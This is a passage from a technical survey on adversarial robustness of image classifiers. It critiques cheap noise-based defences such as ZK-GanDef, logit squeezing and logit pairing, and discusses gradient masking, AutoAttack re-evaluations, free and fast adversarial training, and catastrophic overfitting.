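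The savings differ so much because the adversarial training that ZK-GanDef replaces used different numbers of PGD steps on the two datasets. According to the companion paper, Liu and colleagues trained with 40 steps on MNIST and 7 on CIFAR-10. If standard adversarial training and FGSM training differ only in the number of gradient steps, each extra step took about 2.6 seconds per epoch on MNIST and 14 on CIFAR-10. On that assumption, standard adversarial training with 7 steps on MNIST would have taken about 24 seconds per epoch, and ZK-GanDef would have saved about 63%. With 40 steps on CIFAR-10, it would have saved about 88%. The 92% saving on MNIST is therefore mostly due to the choice of a long attack.

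The measured ratios, 12.7 on MNIST and 2.1 on CIFAR-10, are smaller than the number of passes through the network would suggest. A classifier trained on one noisy copy of each image needs one pair of passes, instead of 41 on MNIST or 8 on CIFAR-10. The savings are smaller partly because ZK-GanDef also processes clean images and runs batches through the classifier to train the discriminator.

ZK-GanDef was also 12% to 13% slower than training on FGSM examples, even though FGSM needs a gradient for each image. Replacing a one-step attack with noise and a discriminator saves no time. ZK-GanDef is therefore preferable to FGSM training only if it is more robust, and in these tests it was, by a wide margin. Training on FGSM examples left only 9.73% accuracy under PGD on MNIST and 33.86% on CIFAR-10.

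### Why hiding noise is not enough

The central assumption of ZK-GanDef is that a classifier whose logits do not reveal random noise will also resist adversarial perturbations. The linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues shows how this can fail, even with noise much stronger than the attack. Suppose that a classifier adds up the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, each with the same weight $w$, and decides between two classes according to whether the score is above or below some threshold. An attacker who moves every value by 0.06 in the same direction changes the score by

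$$0.06 \times 3072 \times w \approx 184w$$

Noise with a standard deviation of 1 moves each value much further, but the movements mostly cancel. The typical change in the score is

$$1 \times \sqrt{3072} \times w \approx 55w$$

The noise is about 17 times larger per pixel, but it moves the score less than a third as far. Only about one noisy copy in 2,300 has noise that reaches 184$w$ in the harmful direction. Liu and colleagues trained for 300 epochs on CIFAR-10, so if each image gets one new noisy copy per epoch, most images never receive noise as harmful as the attack. For a typical copy to match the attack, the noise would need a standard deviation of 3.3, which is larger than the 2-unit range of the pixel values.

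Goodfellow and colleagues also point out that random noise often makes an image easier to classify. They describe adversarial training as a search through noisy versions of an image for the few that are hard to classify, which makes much better use of each training step.

The discriminator does not solve this problem. Suppose that the scores of clean images vary with a standard deviation of 554$w$, ten times the effect of the noise. Variances add, so the scores of noisy images have a standard deviation of

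$$\sqrt{554^2 + 55.4^2}\;w \approx 557w$$

This is only 0.5% wider than before, and a discriminator given one score at a time could hardly do better than chance. Under ZK-GanDef's training objective, this would be a success. But the attack still moves every score by 184$w$, a third of the spread between images, and flips the label of any image whose score is within that distance of the threshold.

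The gap between the effects of random noise and an attack is largest when all the weights are equal. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) shows that, for noise within an ℓ∞ limit, this gap depends on how the weights are distributed. If the classifier uses only one pixel, noise cannot cancel out across pixels, so random noise is about as harmful as an attack of the same size. For weights in a random direction, the gap is still about 80% of its value for equal weights. In the example above, the attack would then move the score by about 147$w$, where $w$ is now the root-mean-square weight, and the noise would still move it by 55$w$.

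#### What noise does teach a classifier

Training on noise is not useless, because accuracy on noisy images and resistance to attack are connected. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, give the exact relation for a linear classifier. If it misclassifies a share μ of the noisy copies of an image, the nearest misclassified point lies at distance

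$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For μ = 1% and σ = 0.1, the nearest error is at a distance of 0.23. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image lies 5.54 away, more than 20 times as far.

For ZK-GanDef, the formula sets a demanding target. Changing each of 3,072 values by 0.06 produces a change of length about 3.3. With σ = 1, the classifier must misclassify fewer than about one in 2,300 noisy copies to keep the nearest error further away than that. A classifier that met this target would have gained real robustness from training on noise.

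Real classifiers fall far short of this. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on noise with σ = 0.15, and it classified 99.9% of noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test images. If their pixels run from 0 to 1, as they seem to, the noise in ZK-GanDef is more than three times as strong. In their experiments, training on noise improved adversarial robustness moderately, and adversarial training improved it more. Later defences that classify many noisy copies of each input and take a vote can use the same relation to guarantee robustness, but ZK-GanDef classifies each image once, without noise.

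#### Whether real networks behave this way

A neural network is not linear, so the argument may not hold for it, as the rounding of pixels on MNIST shows. For photographs, however, the linear approximation works well. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that if the boundary between two classes is nearly flat, random noise must be about $\sqrt{d}$ times as long as the smallest adversarial perturbation to cross it, where $d$ is the number of input values. For CIFAR-10, that factor is about 55. They found that the estimate closely fitted leading image classifiers of the time.

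They also considered an attacker who is limited to $m$ random directions but can choose the worst combination of them. The factor then falls to $\sqrt{d/m}$. If $m$ is 1% of the dimensions, or about 31 directions on CIFAR-10, the smallest successful perturbation is only ten times as long as the worst-case one, so even this limited choice of direction makes an attacker far more dangerous than random noise.

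Ford and colleagues checked the linear relation on networks trained normally, on noise and adversarially. For most test images, the nearest error PGD could find was at roughly the distance the formula predicts from the error rate in noise. The adversarially trained network departed from the prediction the most. Its errors were further away than its accuracy on noise would suggest, a kind of protection that training on noise alone does not aim for.

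For a network trained with noise and squeezing, Shafahi and colleagues plotted the loss around eight CIFAR-10 images, moving in one random direction and in the adversarial direction given by the signs of the input gradient. The loss hardly changed in the random direction but changed a lot in the adversarial one. They presented this as evidence that the network does not mask its gradients. The plot also shows that a network can be almost insensitive to random changes, as ZK-GanDef's discriminator requires, while an attacker who follows the gradient can still raise the loss sharply.

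## 2018–2020: Stronger attacks re-test the cheap defences

Kannan and colleagues measured the robustness of CLP and CLS on MNIST using PGD with the usual 40 small steps. That test works well on adversarially trained networks, where nearly every run of PGD ends at about the same loss. Mosbach and colleagues examined whether it also works on networks trained with noise and a penalty on the logits.

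### Longer attacks on CLP and CLS

Kannan and colleagues had not released their CLP and CLS networks, so Mosbach and colleagues trained their own. They tried many combinations of step size and number of steps, then repeated a strong attack from up to 10,000 random starting points and kept the most harmful result for each image.

The usual attack is quite restricted. With pixels from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.3, it takes 40 steps of 0.01, so it can change a pixel by at most 0.4 after the random start. A pixel that starts at one end of the allowed range, 0.3 below its original value, can never reach the other end. Mosbach and colleagues used 200 steps of about 0.2, which cross the whole range in four steps. These are the accuracies on 1,000 MNIST test images:

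| Training | Clean | 40 small steps, 1 start | 200 large steps, 1 start | 200 large steps, 10,000 starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Noise and CLP | 98.8% | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Noise and CLS | 98.8% | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Clean and PGD images | 99.1% | 95.6% | 93.1% | 88.2% |
| PGD images only | 98.9% | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

The strong attack reduced the measured robustness of CLP and CLS by about 93%, and that of the PGD-trained networks by about 8%. It takes up to two million gradient steps per image, 50,000 times as many as the usual attack. Few researchers would run such an attack routinely, but most of the loss for CLP and CLS occurred with far fewer steps. Taking more and larger steps from a single start roughly halved the measured robustness of both.

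On CIFAR-10, the stronger attack reversed the ranking of the CLS network and the network trained only on PGD images. With 10 steps from one start, CLS had 27.0% accuracy and the PGD-trained network had 16.0%. With 400 larger steps from 100 starts, CLS fell to 1.7% and the PGD-trained network to 6.7%. CLP fell from 2.8% to zero. Mosbach and colleagues used a small classifier and a perturbation limit of 16/255 here, twice the usual one, so even adversarial training gave little protection. Their MNIST results are better evidence that adversarial training holds up under strong attack.

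They found a clearer difference on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, with attacks aimed at a randomly chosen wrong class. Accuracy fell from 12.8% to 0.8% with CLS, and from 25.5% to 16.3% with training only on PGD images.

### Loss surfaces that trap PGD

Mosbach and colleagues plotted the loss around individual images, along two random directions, to see why the usual attack had failed. For networks trained with CLP and CLS, the loss surface could be badly distorted, with many separate peaks. PGD climbs towards higher loss, so with small steps it goes up the nearest peak and stays there, even if that peak is too low to change the predicted class. Large steps can cross the dips between peaks, and starting from a new point may lead PGD to a higher peak.

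They also ran PGD 10,000 times on single images and plotted the final losses. The loss is minus the logarithm of the true class's probability. With ten classes, a loss above ln 10, or about 2.30, guarantees an error, because the true class then has a probability below 10% and at least one of the other nine must have a higher one. For some images, only a few of the 10,000 runs ended above that threshold.

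Suppose that a share $p$ of starting points leads to an adversarial example. The chance that at least one of $R$ runs finds it is

$$1 - (1-p)^R$$

If $p$ is one in 1,000, at least one of ten runs succeeds about 1% of the time, but at least one of 10,000 runs succeeds more than 99.99% of the time. Accuracy can therefore look stable in a test with a few restarts, because each restart lowers it only slightly, even if most images have adversarial examples.

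An attack that doesn't use the network's gradients can still get stuck at a low peak on the same loss surface. Mosbach and colleagues also tried SPSA, which estimates the gradient by comparing the loss at many random points nearby, then follows that estimate uphill. From one starting point, SPSA left CLS with 54.1% accuracy on MNIST, while PGD with large steps left it with 39.0%.

### Adversarial logit pairing

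Kannan and colleagues mainly proposed adversarial logit pairing (ALP), which pairs each clean image with its PGD-perturbed copy. ALP needs PGD during training, so it isn't a low-compute defence, but its evaluation had the same problem. On ImageNet at ε = 16/255, they reported 27.9% accuracy under attacks aimed at a chosen wrong class, compared with 1.5% for standard adversarial training.

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked the models released by Kannan and colleagues. Raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 in the original evaluation code reduced accuracy significantly. With up to 1,000 steps, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the network gave the attacker's chosen class for 98.6% of images. If the attacker accepted any wrong class, accuracy was 0.1%. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but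 said their published figures came from other, unreleased models.

Engstrom and colleagues found that the loss surface around the ALP network was sometimes bumpier than around an undefended one, with unusually low loss close to the image. PGD needed more steps but still succeeded. They also noted that, unlike standard adversarial training, ALP training applied the classification loss to clean images as well as adversarial ones, and aimed its PGD examples at particular wrong classes instead of maximising the loss.

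ALP did better on smaller datasets. In Mosbach and colleagues' strongest MNIST test, adding ALP to training on clean and PGD images raised accuracy from 88.2% to 89.9%, but adding it to training on PGD images alone lowered accuracy from 88.0% to 85.7%. The test used only 1,000 images, so each figure has a standard error of about one percentage point. ALP may help a little, but these results fall far short of the improvement Kannan and colleagues claimed.

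Part of any benefit from adversarial logit pairing (ALP) seems to come from smaller logits. *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods* (Summers and Dinneen, 2019) reports that ALP cut the variance of a CIFAR-10 network's logits from 8.31 to 4.02. Adding a logit-squeezing penalty to standard adversarial training, without pairing, gave slightly more than half of ALP's improvement under 10-step PGD.

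### The case for label smoothing and squeezing

Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues argued in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* that either technique, combined with noise, could replace adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, they used a much larger network, stronger noise and a heavier penalty than Mosbach and colleagues. Under 20-step PGD, several of their networks were more accurate than Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, which scored 45.84%.

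Shafahi and colleagues knew that a distorted loss surface could produce such figures, so they ran further tests on one squeezed network. One test, a sanity check from Athalye and Carlini (2018), removes the perturbation limit. An attacker who can change an image completely should always succeed, so any remaining accuracy means the attack is broken. The squeezed network's accuracy fell to 14.48% at ε = 50/255 and to zero at 255/255. This rules out a complete failure of PGD, but not a partial failure at 8/255, where the attack could still get stuck at low local maxima of the loss.

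They then made the attack at 8/255 stronger, in two separate ways:

| Attack on the squeezed network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 20 steps on cross-entropy, 1 start | 52.30% |
| 20 steps on cross-entropy, 9 starts | 49.86% |
| 20 steps on the CW loss | 49.73% |
| 100 steps on the CW loss | 42.36% |
| 400 steps on the CW loss | 41.58% |
| 1,000 steps on the CW loss | 40.94% |

Shafahi and colleagues acknowledged that the network was less robust than the adversarially trained one under the longest attack. They still considered this a good tradeoff because the network's clean accuracy was about three percentage points higher and its training needed a quarter as many passes through the network.

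The squeezed network's accuracy levelled off after a few hundred attack steps instead of collapsing as the CLS network's had, and its loss surface looked smooth in the eight images that Shafahi and colleagues plotted. However, they never combined many steps with many starts, and nine starts are too few to find adversarial examples that few starting points lead to. On MNIST they reported only 40-step attacks, and Mosbach and colleagues' CLS network had also seemed robust under a 40-step attack.

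Some other results in the paper look more like gradient masking. A network trained with heavy label smoothing and noise had 53.93% accuracy under PGD with the cross-entropy loss but 40.68% with the CW loss. For another network, accuracy dropped from 46.82% to 19.27% with the same change of loss, while for the adversarially trained network the two figures differed by about one point. Where the CW loss exposed so many more adversarial examples, the cross-entropy gradient must have been a poor guide for finding them.

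In another case, one-step FGSM cut accuracy to 2.04%, but 20-step PGD cut it only to 33.89%, even though an iterative attack should find nearly every adversarial example that a single step finds. The same network scored about 10%, the rate expected from random guessing, on all six sets of transferred examples. That could be a sign of masking or a measurement error.

The claim of better black-box robustness has a different weakness. Shafahi and colleagues attacked their networks with examples made on a public adversarially trained model. Their label-smoothed network kept about 72% accuracy under transferred 7-step PGD, compared with 63% to 64% for the adversarially trained network. But the latter figures come from Mądry and colleagues, who attacked that network with examples made on an independently trained copy of it. Examples usually transfer better between networks trained in the same way,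 so the comparison favours Shafahi and colleagues' networks.

On CIFAR-100, the squeezed network had 26.00% accuracy under 200-step PGD, compared with 16.50% for adversarial training. However, the adversarially trained baseline had used only two-step PGD in training. The squeezed network took 28.8 hours to train, compared with 34.3 hours for the baseline, as most of the time saved was used to train the squeezed network for longer.

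#### Tests without gradients

Summers and Dinneen found that label smoothing, even without noise, could give more than 40% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 10-step PGD. They also found that moving only 1% of the label's weight onto the wrong classes raised accuracy under FGSM from 6.1% to 38.3%, while accuracy under PGD rose much more gradually. This probably disrupted the one-step attack more than it removed adversarial examples.

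Kanai, Yamada and colleagues (2020), in *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness*, tested squeezing and smoothing with SPSA and with Square Attack, AutoAttack's random search. They trained without noise, so their work is not a re-test of Shafahi and colleagues' networks. For a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the accuracies were:

| Training | SPSA | Square Attack |
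|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Squeezing | 42.1% | 30.2% |
| Label smoothing | 16.3% | 38.4% |
| Standard adversarial training | 60.6% | 59.7% |

Kanai and colleagues concluded that these penalties do more than mask gradients. Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients, still failed on about a third of the images. This is reasonable evidence of some real robustness, although both attacks were short and Square Attack on its own can miss most of the adversarial examples that AutoAttack finds. Adversarial training did far better under both attacks.

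Kanai and colleagues showed that small logits alone do not make a network robust. They added a tanh function just before the final probabilities, which kept the logits small. The values going into the tanh could still be very large, and networks where they were large remained vulnerable. This result agrees with Shafahi and colleagues' linear formula.

### AutoAttack re-tests published defences

By 2020, researchers needed a way to compare defences without designing a new attack for each one. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published classifiers whose predictions involve no randomness. For all but one, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them and more than 30 for eight. The exception was a network whose developers had already tested it with 180 restarts of 200-step PGD.

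These results on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 include two of the methods discussed with the jointly trained generators:

| Training | Published | APGD on cross-entropy | Targeted APGD | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| L2L-DA | 37.40% | 37.76% | 34.96% | 44.33% | 34.95% |
| Feature scattering | 60.6% | 64.42% | 37.29% | 59.12% | 36.64% |
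| Adversarial interpolation | 68.7% | 71.40% | 37.54% | 66.88% | 36.45% |

L2L-DA, the generator that builds varied perturbations over several rounds, lost only 2.5 points under the stronger attacks, so its developers' original measurement was fairly accurate. It was less robust than standard adversarial training, though its much smaller network may explain part of the difference.

Feature-scattering training lost 24 points of accuracy when re-tested. Zhang and Wang proposed the method in 2019. It creates training perturbations by pushing the features of a whole batch away from those of the clean images, and measures the movement with an optimal-transport distance, as Baytaş and Deb later did in Robustness-via-Synthesis. Neither Square Attack nor attacks that followed the cross-entropy loss exposed much weakness in the defence, but targeted APGD, which tries each wrong class in turn, cut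 accuracy to 37.29%. Robustness-via-Synthesis shows a similar pattern, with much lower accuracy under CW than under PGD.

Under AutoAttack, the robust accuracy of adversarial interpolation training fell from 68.7% to 36.45%, and most of its advantage disappeared. This undermines the 79.20% that Jiang and colleagues reported for combining it with their learned attacker. Croce and Hein did not test the combination, but interpolation seems to have contributed much of the combination's apparent robustness.

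Some defences did no better than an undefended network unless they also used adversarial examples. Pang, Xu and colleagues had proposed a new loss for training classifiers. AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of a network trained with this loss, but without adversarial training, from a published 31.4% to zero. APGD on cross-entropy had left the same network with 89.48%. When adversarial training was added, AutoAttack reduced accuracy from 55.0% to 43.48%. JEM, the classifier that also generates images, does not train on adversarial examples either, and the accuracy of its most robust version fell from about 47.6% to 9.92%.

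On MNIST, the strongest attack was usually Square Attack, which does not use gradients. It lowered L2L-DA's accuracy from the published 94.61% to 88.00%, while APGD left it at 93.56% or higher. The full AutoAttack lowered it to 87.99%.

Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network was 44.04% accurate under AutoAttack, three points below its published figure. Shafahi and colleagues' squeezed network had already fallen to 40.94% in their own longest test, so the advantage they found under 20-step PGD disappears even without running AutoAttack on the squeezed network.

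A model can score well on AutoAttack without being robust. Boytsov (2025) built randomised ensembles of classifiers that had 90.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the full AutoAttack but 18.2% under an adaptive attack. His aim was to expose this weakness in AutoAttack, not to propose a defence.

### Warning signs of masking in ZK-GanDef's results

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues point out that many defences have seemed robust only because gradient-based attacks failed on them. Such failures can come from a bug in the evaluation code rather than from the defence itself. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) noticed clear signs of gradient masking in the evaluation of SABRE, a defence accepted at a leading security conference. He traced them to such a bug, and correcting a single line cut SABRE's robust accuracy to 0%.

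Several patterns in published results can reveal the problem without a new attack. Most of them involve an attack doing worse than one that should be weaker. Applied to ZK-GanDef, the defence that trains a classifier to hide random noise from a discriminator, they give a mixed picture:

| Warning sign | ZK-GanDef's published results |
|---|---|
| A normally weaker attack does more damage | Present on CIFAR-10: 46.27% under BIM, 54.85% under PGD |
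| Accuracy changes a lot when the attack follows a different loss | Present on CIFAR-10: 54.85% under PGD, 47.22% under CW |
| Accuracy is higher under attack than on clean images | Present on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 under DeepFool |
| Accuracy keeps falling with more steps, larger steps or more restarts | Not tested |
| Transferred examples do more damage than white-box attacks | Not tested |
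| A gradient-free attack succeeds where PGD fails | Not tested |
| An attack without a perturbation limit leaves some accuracy | Not tested |

The gap between BIM and PGD would mean little by itself, since Liu and colleagues found a smaller gap of the same kind for adversarially trained networks. The DeepFool results are more revealing. Liu and colleagues used DeepFool and CW to show that training on Gaussian noise also protects against very different perturbations:

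| Dataset | Clean | DeepFool | CW | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.95% | 98.72% | 98.46% | 98.71% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 81.95% | 89.52% | 66.43% | 63.34% |
| CIFAR-10 | 79.33% | 86.08% | 47.22% | 54.85% |

Worst-case robust accuracy cannot be higher than clean accuracy, because the attacker can always leave the image unchanged. On Fashion-MNIST, the classifier misclassified 18.05% of clean images but only 10.48% of images after DeepFool. If the clean and attacked figures come from the same test images, DeepFool corrected at least 42% of the classifier's original mistakes on Fashion-MNIST and at least 32% on CIFAR-10.

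A likely explanation is the way DeepFool works. At each step it treats the classifier as linear and moves the image just far enough to cross the nearest boundary of its current class. If the classifier has already mislabelled the image, crossing that boundary may put it in the right class. If the image starts out correctly classified, crossing the boundary should produce an error, so a working DeepFool attack normally fools the network on almost every image. Researchers then judge robustness by the size of the perturbations needed.

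Liu and colleagues suggest that DeepFool examples are easier to defend against because DeepFool looks for smaller perturbations. But a small perturbation that fools the classifier is a more serious failure than a large one, and a perturbation that doesn't fool it is not an adversarial example. Liu and colleagues do not report the perturbation sizes. The DeepFool figures therefore do not measure ZK-GanDef's worst-case robustness or support the claim that its protection extends to other attacks.

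The CW results are more informative. On CIFAR-10, CW left 47.22% accuracy, 7.6 points less than PGD did and close to the 46.27% left by BIM. On Fashion-MNIST, PGD was the stronger attack, leaving 63.34%. However, Liu and colleagues gave CW the same settings as PGD, so the attack was short. They also don't say how many restarts they used, and they report no gradient-free attack.

The missing gradient-free attack matters most on MNIST, where ZK-GanDef lost only a quarter of a percentage point under PGD. Croce and Hein tested an MNIST classifier by Atzmon and colleagues with very similar accuracy, 99.35% on clean images and 99.10% under APGD on cross-entropy. The gradient-free Square Attack cut its accuracy to 90.86%, so it was still robust, but less so than under APGD. Another MNIST defence in the same re-test fell from a published accuracy of 64.25% to zero. Liu and colleagues' results are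 compatible with either outcome for ZK-GanDef.

Nobody appears to have published an independent re-test of ZK-GanDef, although its code is public. The most similar defences, CLP and CLS, almost completely failed under stronger attacks. ZK-GanDef penalises the logits differently and trains on clean images as well, so it might do better. But its published results come from the kind of short attack that had made CLP and CLS look more robust than they were, so they do not show that it can match standard adversarial training.

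## 2019–2026: Lowering the cost of gradient-based adversarial training

The main argument for training on noise was speed. ZK-GanDef roughly halved training time on CIFAR-10 compared with 7-step PGD. But in April 2019, the month ZK-GanDef came out, Shafahi and colleagues released *Adversarial Training for Free!*, which describes how to train on gradient-based adversarial examples with about as much computation as ordinary training.

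### Free adversarial training

In K-step PGD training, K backward passes change the image and one more changes the weights. A single backward pass can do both. Suppose the network's first layer computes $a = W(x+\delta)$. The two gradients are then

$$\nabla_W L = (\nabla_a L)\,(x+\delta)^\top, \qquad \nabla_\delta L = W^\top\, \nabla_a L$$

Nearly all the computation goes into $\nabla_a L$, which the backward pass obtains by going through every later layer. Ordinary training uses it only to compute the weight gradients. Computing the input gradient too takes one more multiplication.

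"Free" training starts with δ = 0 and repeats these steps $m$ times on each batch:

1. Run one forward and one backward pass on $x+\delta$ to get both gradients.
2. Update the weights.
3. Add $\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta L)$ to δ and clip the result to the range from −ε to ε.

Each new batch starts from the previous batch's final δ. Repeating each batch $m$ times would make training $m$ times longer, so the trainer divides the number of epochs by $m$.

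On CIFAR-10 with $m = 8$ repeats, free training took 785 minutes, compared with 780 for ordinary training and 5,418 for 7-step PGD training. Its robust accuracy under 20-step PGD with ten restarts was 46.33%, compared with 45.53% for PGD training, and its clean accuracy was about one point lower. Robust accuracy was 33.41% with $m = 2$, and raising $m$ to 10 reduced clean accuracy without improving robustness.

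The method also made adversarial training on ImageNet practical for small groups. Kannan and colleagues had used 53 graphics cards, but Shafahi and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 in under 50 hours on four P100 cards. With $m = 4$ and a perturbation limit of 2/255, the model kept 43.4% accuracy under 100-step PGD. At 4/255, free training was less robust than even 2-step PGD training (31.8% against 36.3%), but it took less than a third of the time.

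You Only Propagate Once (YOPO), another method from 2019, also saves backward passes. It reuses the gradient at the first layer's output for several attack steps, which avoids many passes through the rest of the network (*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, 2019). With the same network design and batch size, free training and YOPO had almost identical accuracy under 20-step PGD, at 48.03% and 47.98%.

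Free training remains in use. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) relies on it to produce the adversarially trained networks for its experiments.

### Fast training from a random start

Free training begins its attack on each batch with a perturbation made for other images. Wong, Rice and Kolter, in *Fast is better than free*, suspected that this helped only because it wasn't zero. They went back to FGSM, which most researchers had dismissed as too weak for training, and gave it a random start:

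$$\delta \sim \mathrm{Uniform}(-\epsilon, \epsilon), \qquad \delta \leftarrow \Pi_\epsilon\big(\delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\delta, y))\big)$$

The weights are then ready for an update on $x+\delta$. Each update takes two forward-backward passes, one for the perturbation and one for the weights. These are the CIFAR-10 results at ε = 8/255, under 50-step PGD with ten restarts:

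| Starting point | Step size α | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Previous batch's perturbation | 8/255 | 86.02% | 42.37% |
| Random | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

Wong and colleagues reached 45% robust accuracy in about six minutes on one RTX 2080 Ti, a consumer graphics card. They measured 83 hours for Mądry and colleagues' original PGD code on their own hardware. Most of that difference has nothing to do with the attack. They used a different network, a learning rate that rises and then falls so that training needs fewer epochs, and lower-precision arithmetic. With the same speed-ups for every method, the times to reach 45% were much closer:

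| Training | Epochs | Passes per image per epoch | Total passes per image | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7-step PGD | 10 | 8 | 80 | 17.5 |
| Free ($m = 8$, counting each repeat as an epoch) | 80 | 1 | 80 | 17.4 |
| Fast | 15 | 2 | 30 | 6.3 |

Free training needed the fewest passes per update, but it needed so many more updates that it took as long as PGD. Fast training was less than three times as fast as either. PGD also gained more from longer training. After 40 epochs and 69 minutes, it reached 50.69% robust accuracy, compared with fast training's best result of 46.06%.

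On ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 2/255, fast training matched free training's robust accuracy of 43.4% in 12 hours on four RTX 2080 Ti cards. Free training took 52 hours on the same hardware, or 39 with lower-precision arithmetic, but its clean accuracy was about 3.5 points higher.

Wong and colleagues also tested small MNIST networks with an exact solver, which can prove that no perturbation within the limit changes the network's prediction. At ε = 0.1, networks trained with the fast method were provably robust on 96.8% of images, compared with 96.7% for PGD-trained networks. These figures don't depend on an attack, so gradient masking cannot inflate them.

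### Spreading one attack over many epochs

Liu, Khalil and Khreishah, who also developed ZK-GanDef, studied gradient-based adversarial training in *Using Intuition from Empirical Properties to Simplify Adversarial Training Defense* (2019). They found that splitting BIM into more, smaller steps soon stops strengthening the attack, and that roughly the first six of ten steps accounted for most of its effect. They concluded that adversarial training could use the intermediate examples instead of waiting for the final ones.

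Their method therefore takes one attack step per epoch, starting from the perturbation it saved for the same image in the previous epoch:

$$\delta^{(e+1)} = \Pi_\epsilon\Big(\delta^{(e)} + \frac{\epsilon}{n_1}\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta_e, x+\delta^{(e)}, y)\big)\Big)$$

After $n_2$ epochs it resets δ to zero. *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2019) also reuses perturbations across epochs, on the grounds that adversarial examples made for the network in one epoch still fool it in the next.

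Liu, Khalil and Khreishah (2020), in *Using Single-Step Adversarial Training to Defend Iterative Adversarial Examples*, named the method SIM-Adv and extended it to CIFAR-10. There they set $n_1 = 2$ and $n_2 = 10$, so a perturbation can reach the limit of 8/255 in two epochs and stay near it for the other eight. They measured these accuracies and training times on an RTX 2070:

| Training | Clean | FGSM | 20-step BIM | 20-step PGD | Hours |
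|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIM-Adv | 77.21% | 54.12% | 43.69% | 43.78% | 7.4 |
| 7-step BIM | 80.83% | 56.32% | 46.77% | 46.80% | 30.9 |
| 7-step PGD | 81.08% | 56.08% | 46.73% | 46.74% | – |
| Free ($m = 8$) | 73.96% | 48.96% | 38.68% | 38.63% | 7.2 |

SIM-Adv cut training time by 76.03% compared with 7-step BIM training. The paper's abstract gives the accuracy loss on CIFAR-10 as "less than 3.78%", but the 3.78-point gap comes from Fashion-MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the loss under BIM and PGD was about 3.1 percentage points.

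Liu and colleagues tested SIM-Adv only with white-box FGSM, BIM and PGD, using 20 steps on CIFAR-10 and 40 on the greyscale datasets. They report no results with restarts, CW, a gradient-free attack or AutoAttack, so its accuracy under a stronger attack is unknown. Still, the results look more reliable than ZK-GanDef's, because accuracies under BIM and PGD are within 0.1 points of each other on CIFAR-10, and both attacks reduce accuracy more than FGSM, as expected.

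Liu and colleagues' version of free training failed on MNIST, keeping 95.94% accuracy under FGSM but only 0.70% under PGD. They blamed its large steps, which explore few of the allowed perturbations. The same gap between FGSM and PGD accuracy appears in many failed attempts at single-step training.

### Catastrophic overfitting

In catastrophic overfitting, a network that was becoming robust suddenly loses nearly all its accuracy under PGD, while its accuracy under FGSM stays high or rises. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded the collapse by saving a CIFAR-10 network every 25 batches. Accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch, and the steep part of the fall took 75 batches, about a fifth of an epoch. Clean accuracy rose at the same time, so someone watching only the usual training figures would have missed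 the collapse.

A small PGD test can detect the problem. Wong and colleagues ran 5-step PGD on a single training batch at the end of each epoch and stopped training when accuracy fell sharply. Keeping the weights from before the collapse gave their two failed versions robust accuracies of 38.86% for the zero start and 40.38% for the 16/255 step. Clean accuracy was only about 71% because training ended early. A test that is too weak can miss the problem. In Pan's experiment, accuracy under 3-step PGD rose to 86% while 10-step PGD was defeating the network.

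#### Why one step stops working

FGSM finds the worst perturbation exactly if the loss rises in a straight line, but a network can learn to bend the loss surface. Let $g$ be the input gradient at the start of the step, $p = \mathrm{sign}(g)$ its direction and $g'$ the gradient at the end. The ratio

$$v = \frac{p^\top g'}{\|g\|_1}$$

compares the slope at the end of the step with the slope at the start. If the loss follows a quadratic curve in between, the step raises it by

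$$L(x+\alpha p) - L(x) = \alpha\,\|g\|_1\,\frac{1+v}{2}$$

On a straight slope, $v = 1$ and the attack increases the loss by the full amount. At $v = -1$, the slope has reversed and the "adversarial" image has the same loss as the original. The loss peaks halfway along the step, and PGD can find the peak by taking smaller steps. The network has lowered its training loss without becoming robust, and from then on it trains on images that are no harder than ordinary ones.

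Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) observed this kind of bending in *SORA*. They trained a network with a fixed FGSM step of 8/255 until it collapsed, then attacked it with other step sizes. Accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 but stayed high at 6/255. They call this *epsilon overfitting* because the network is robust only to perturbations of particular sizes, rather than to all perturbations within the limit.

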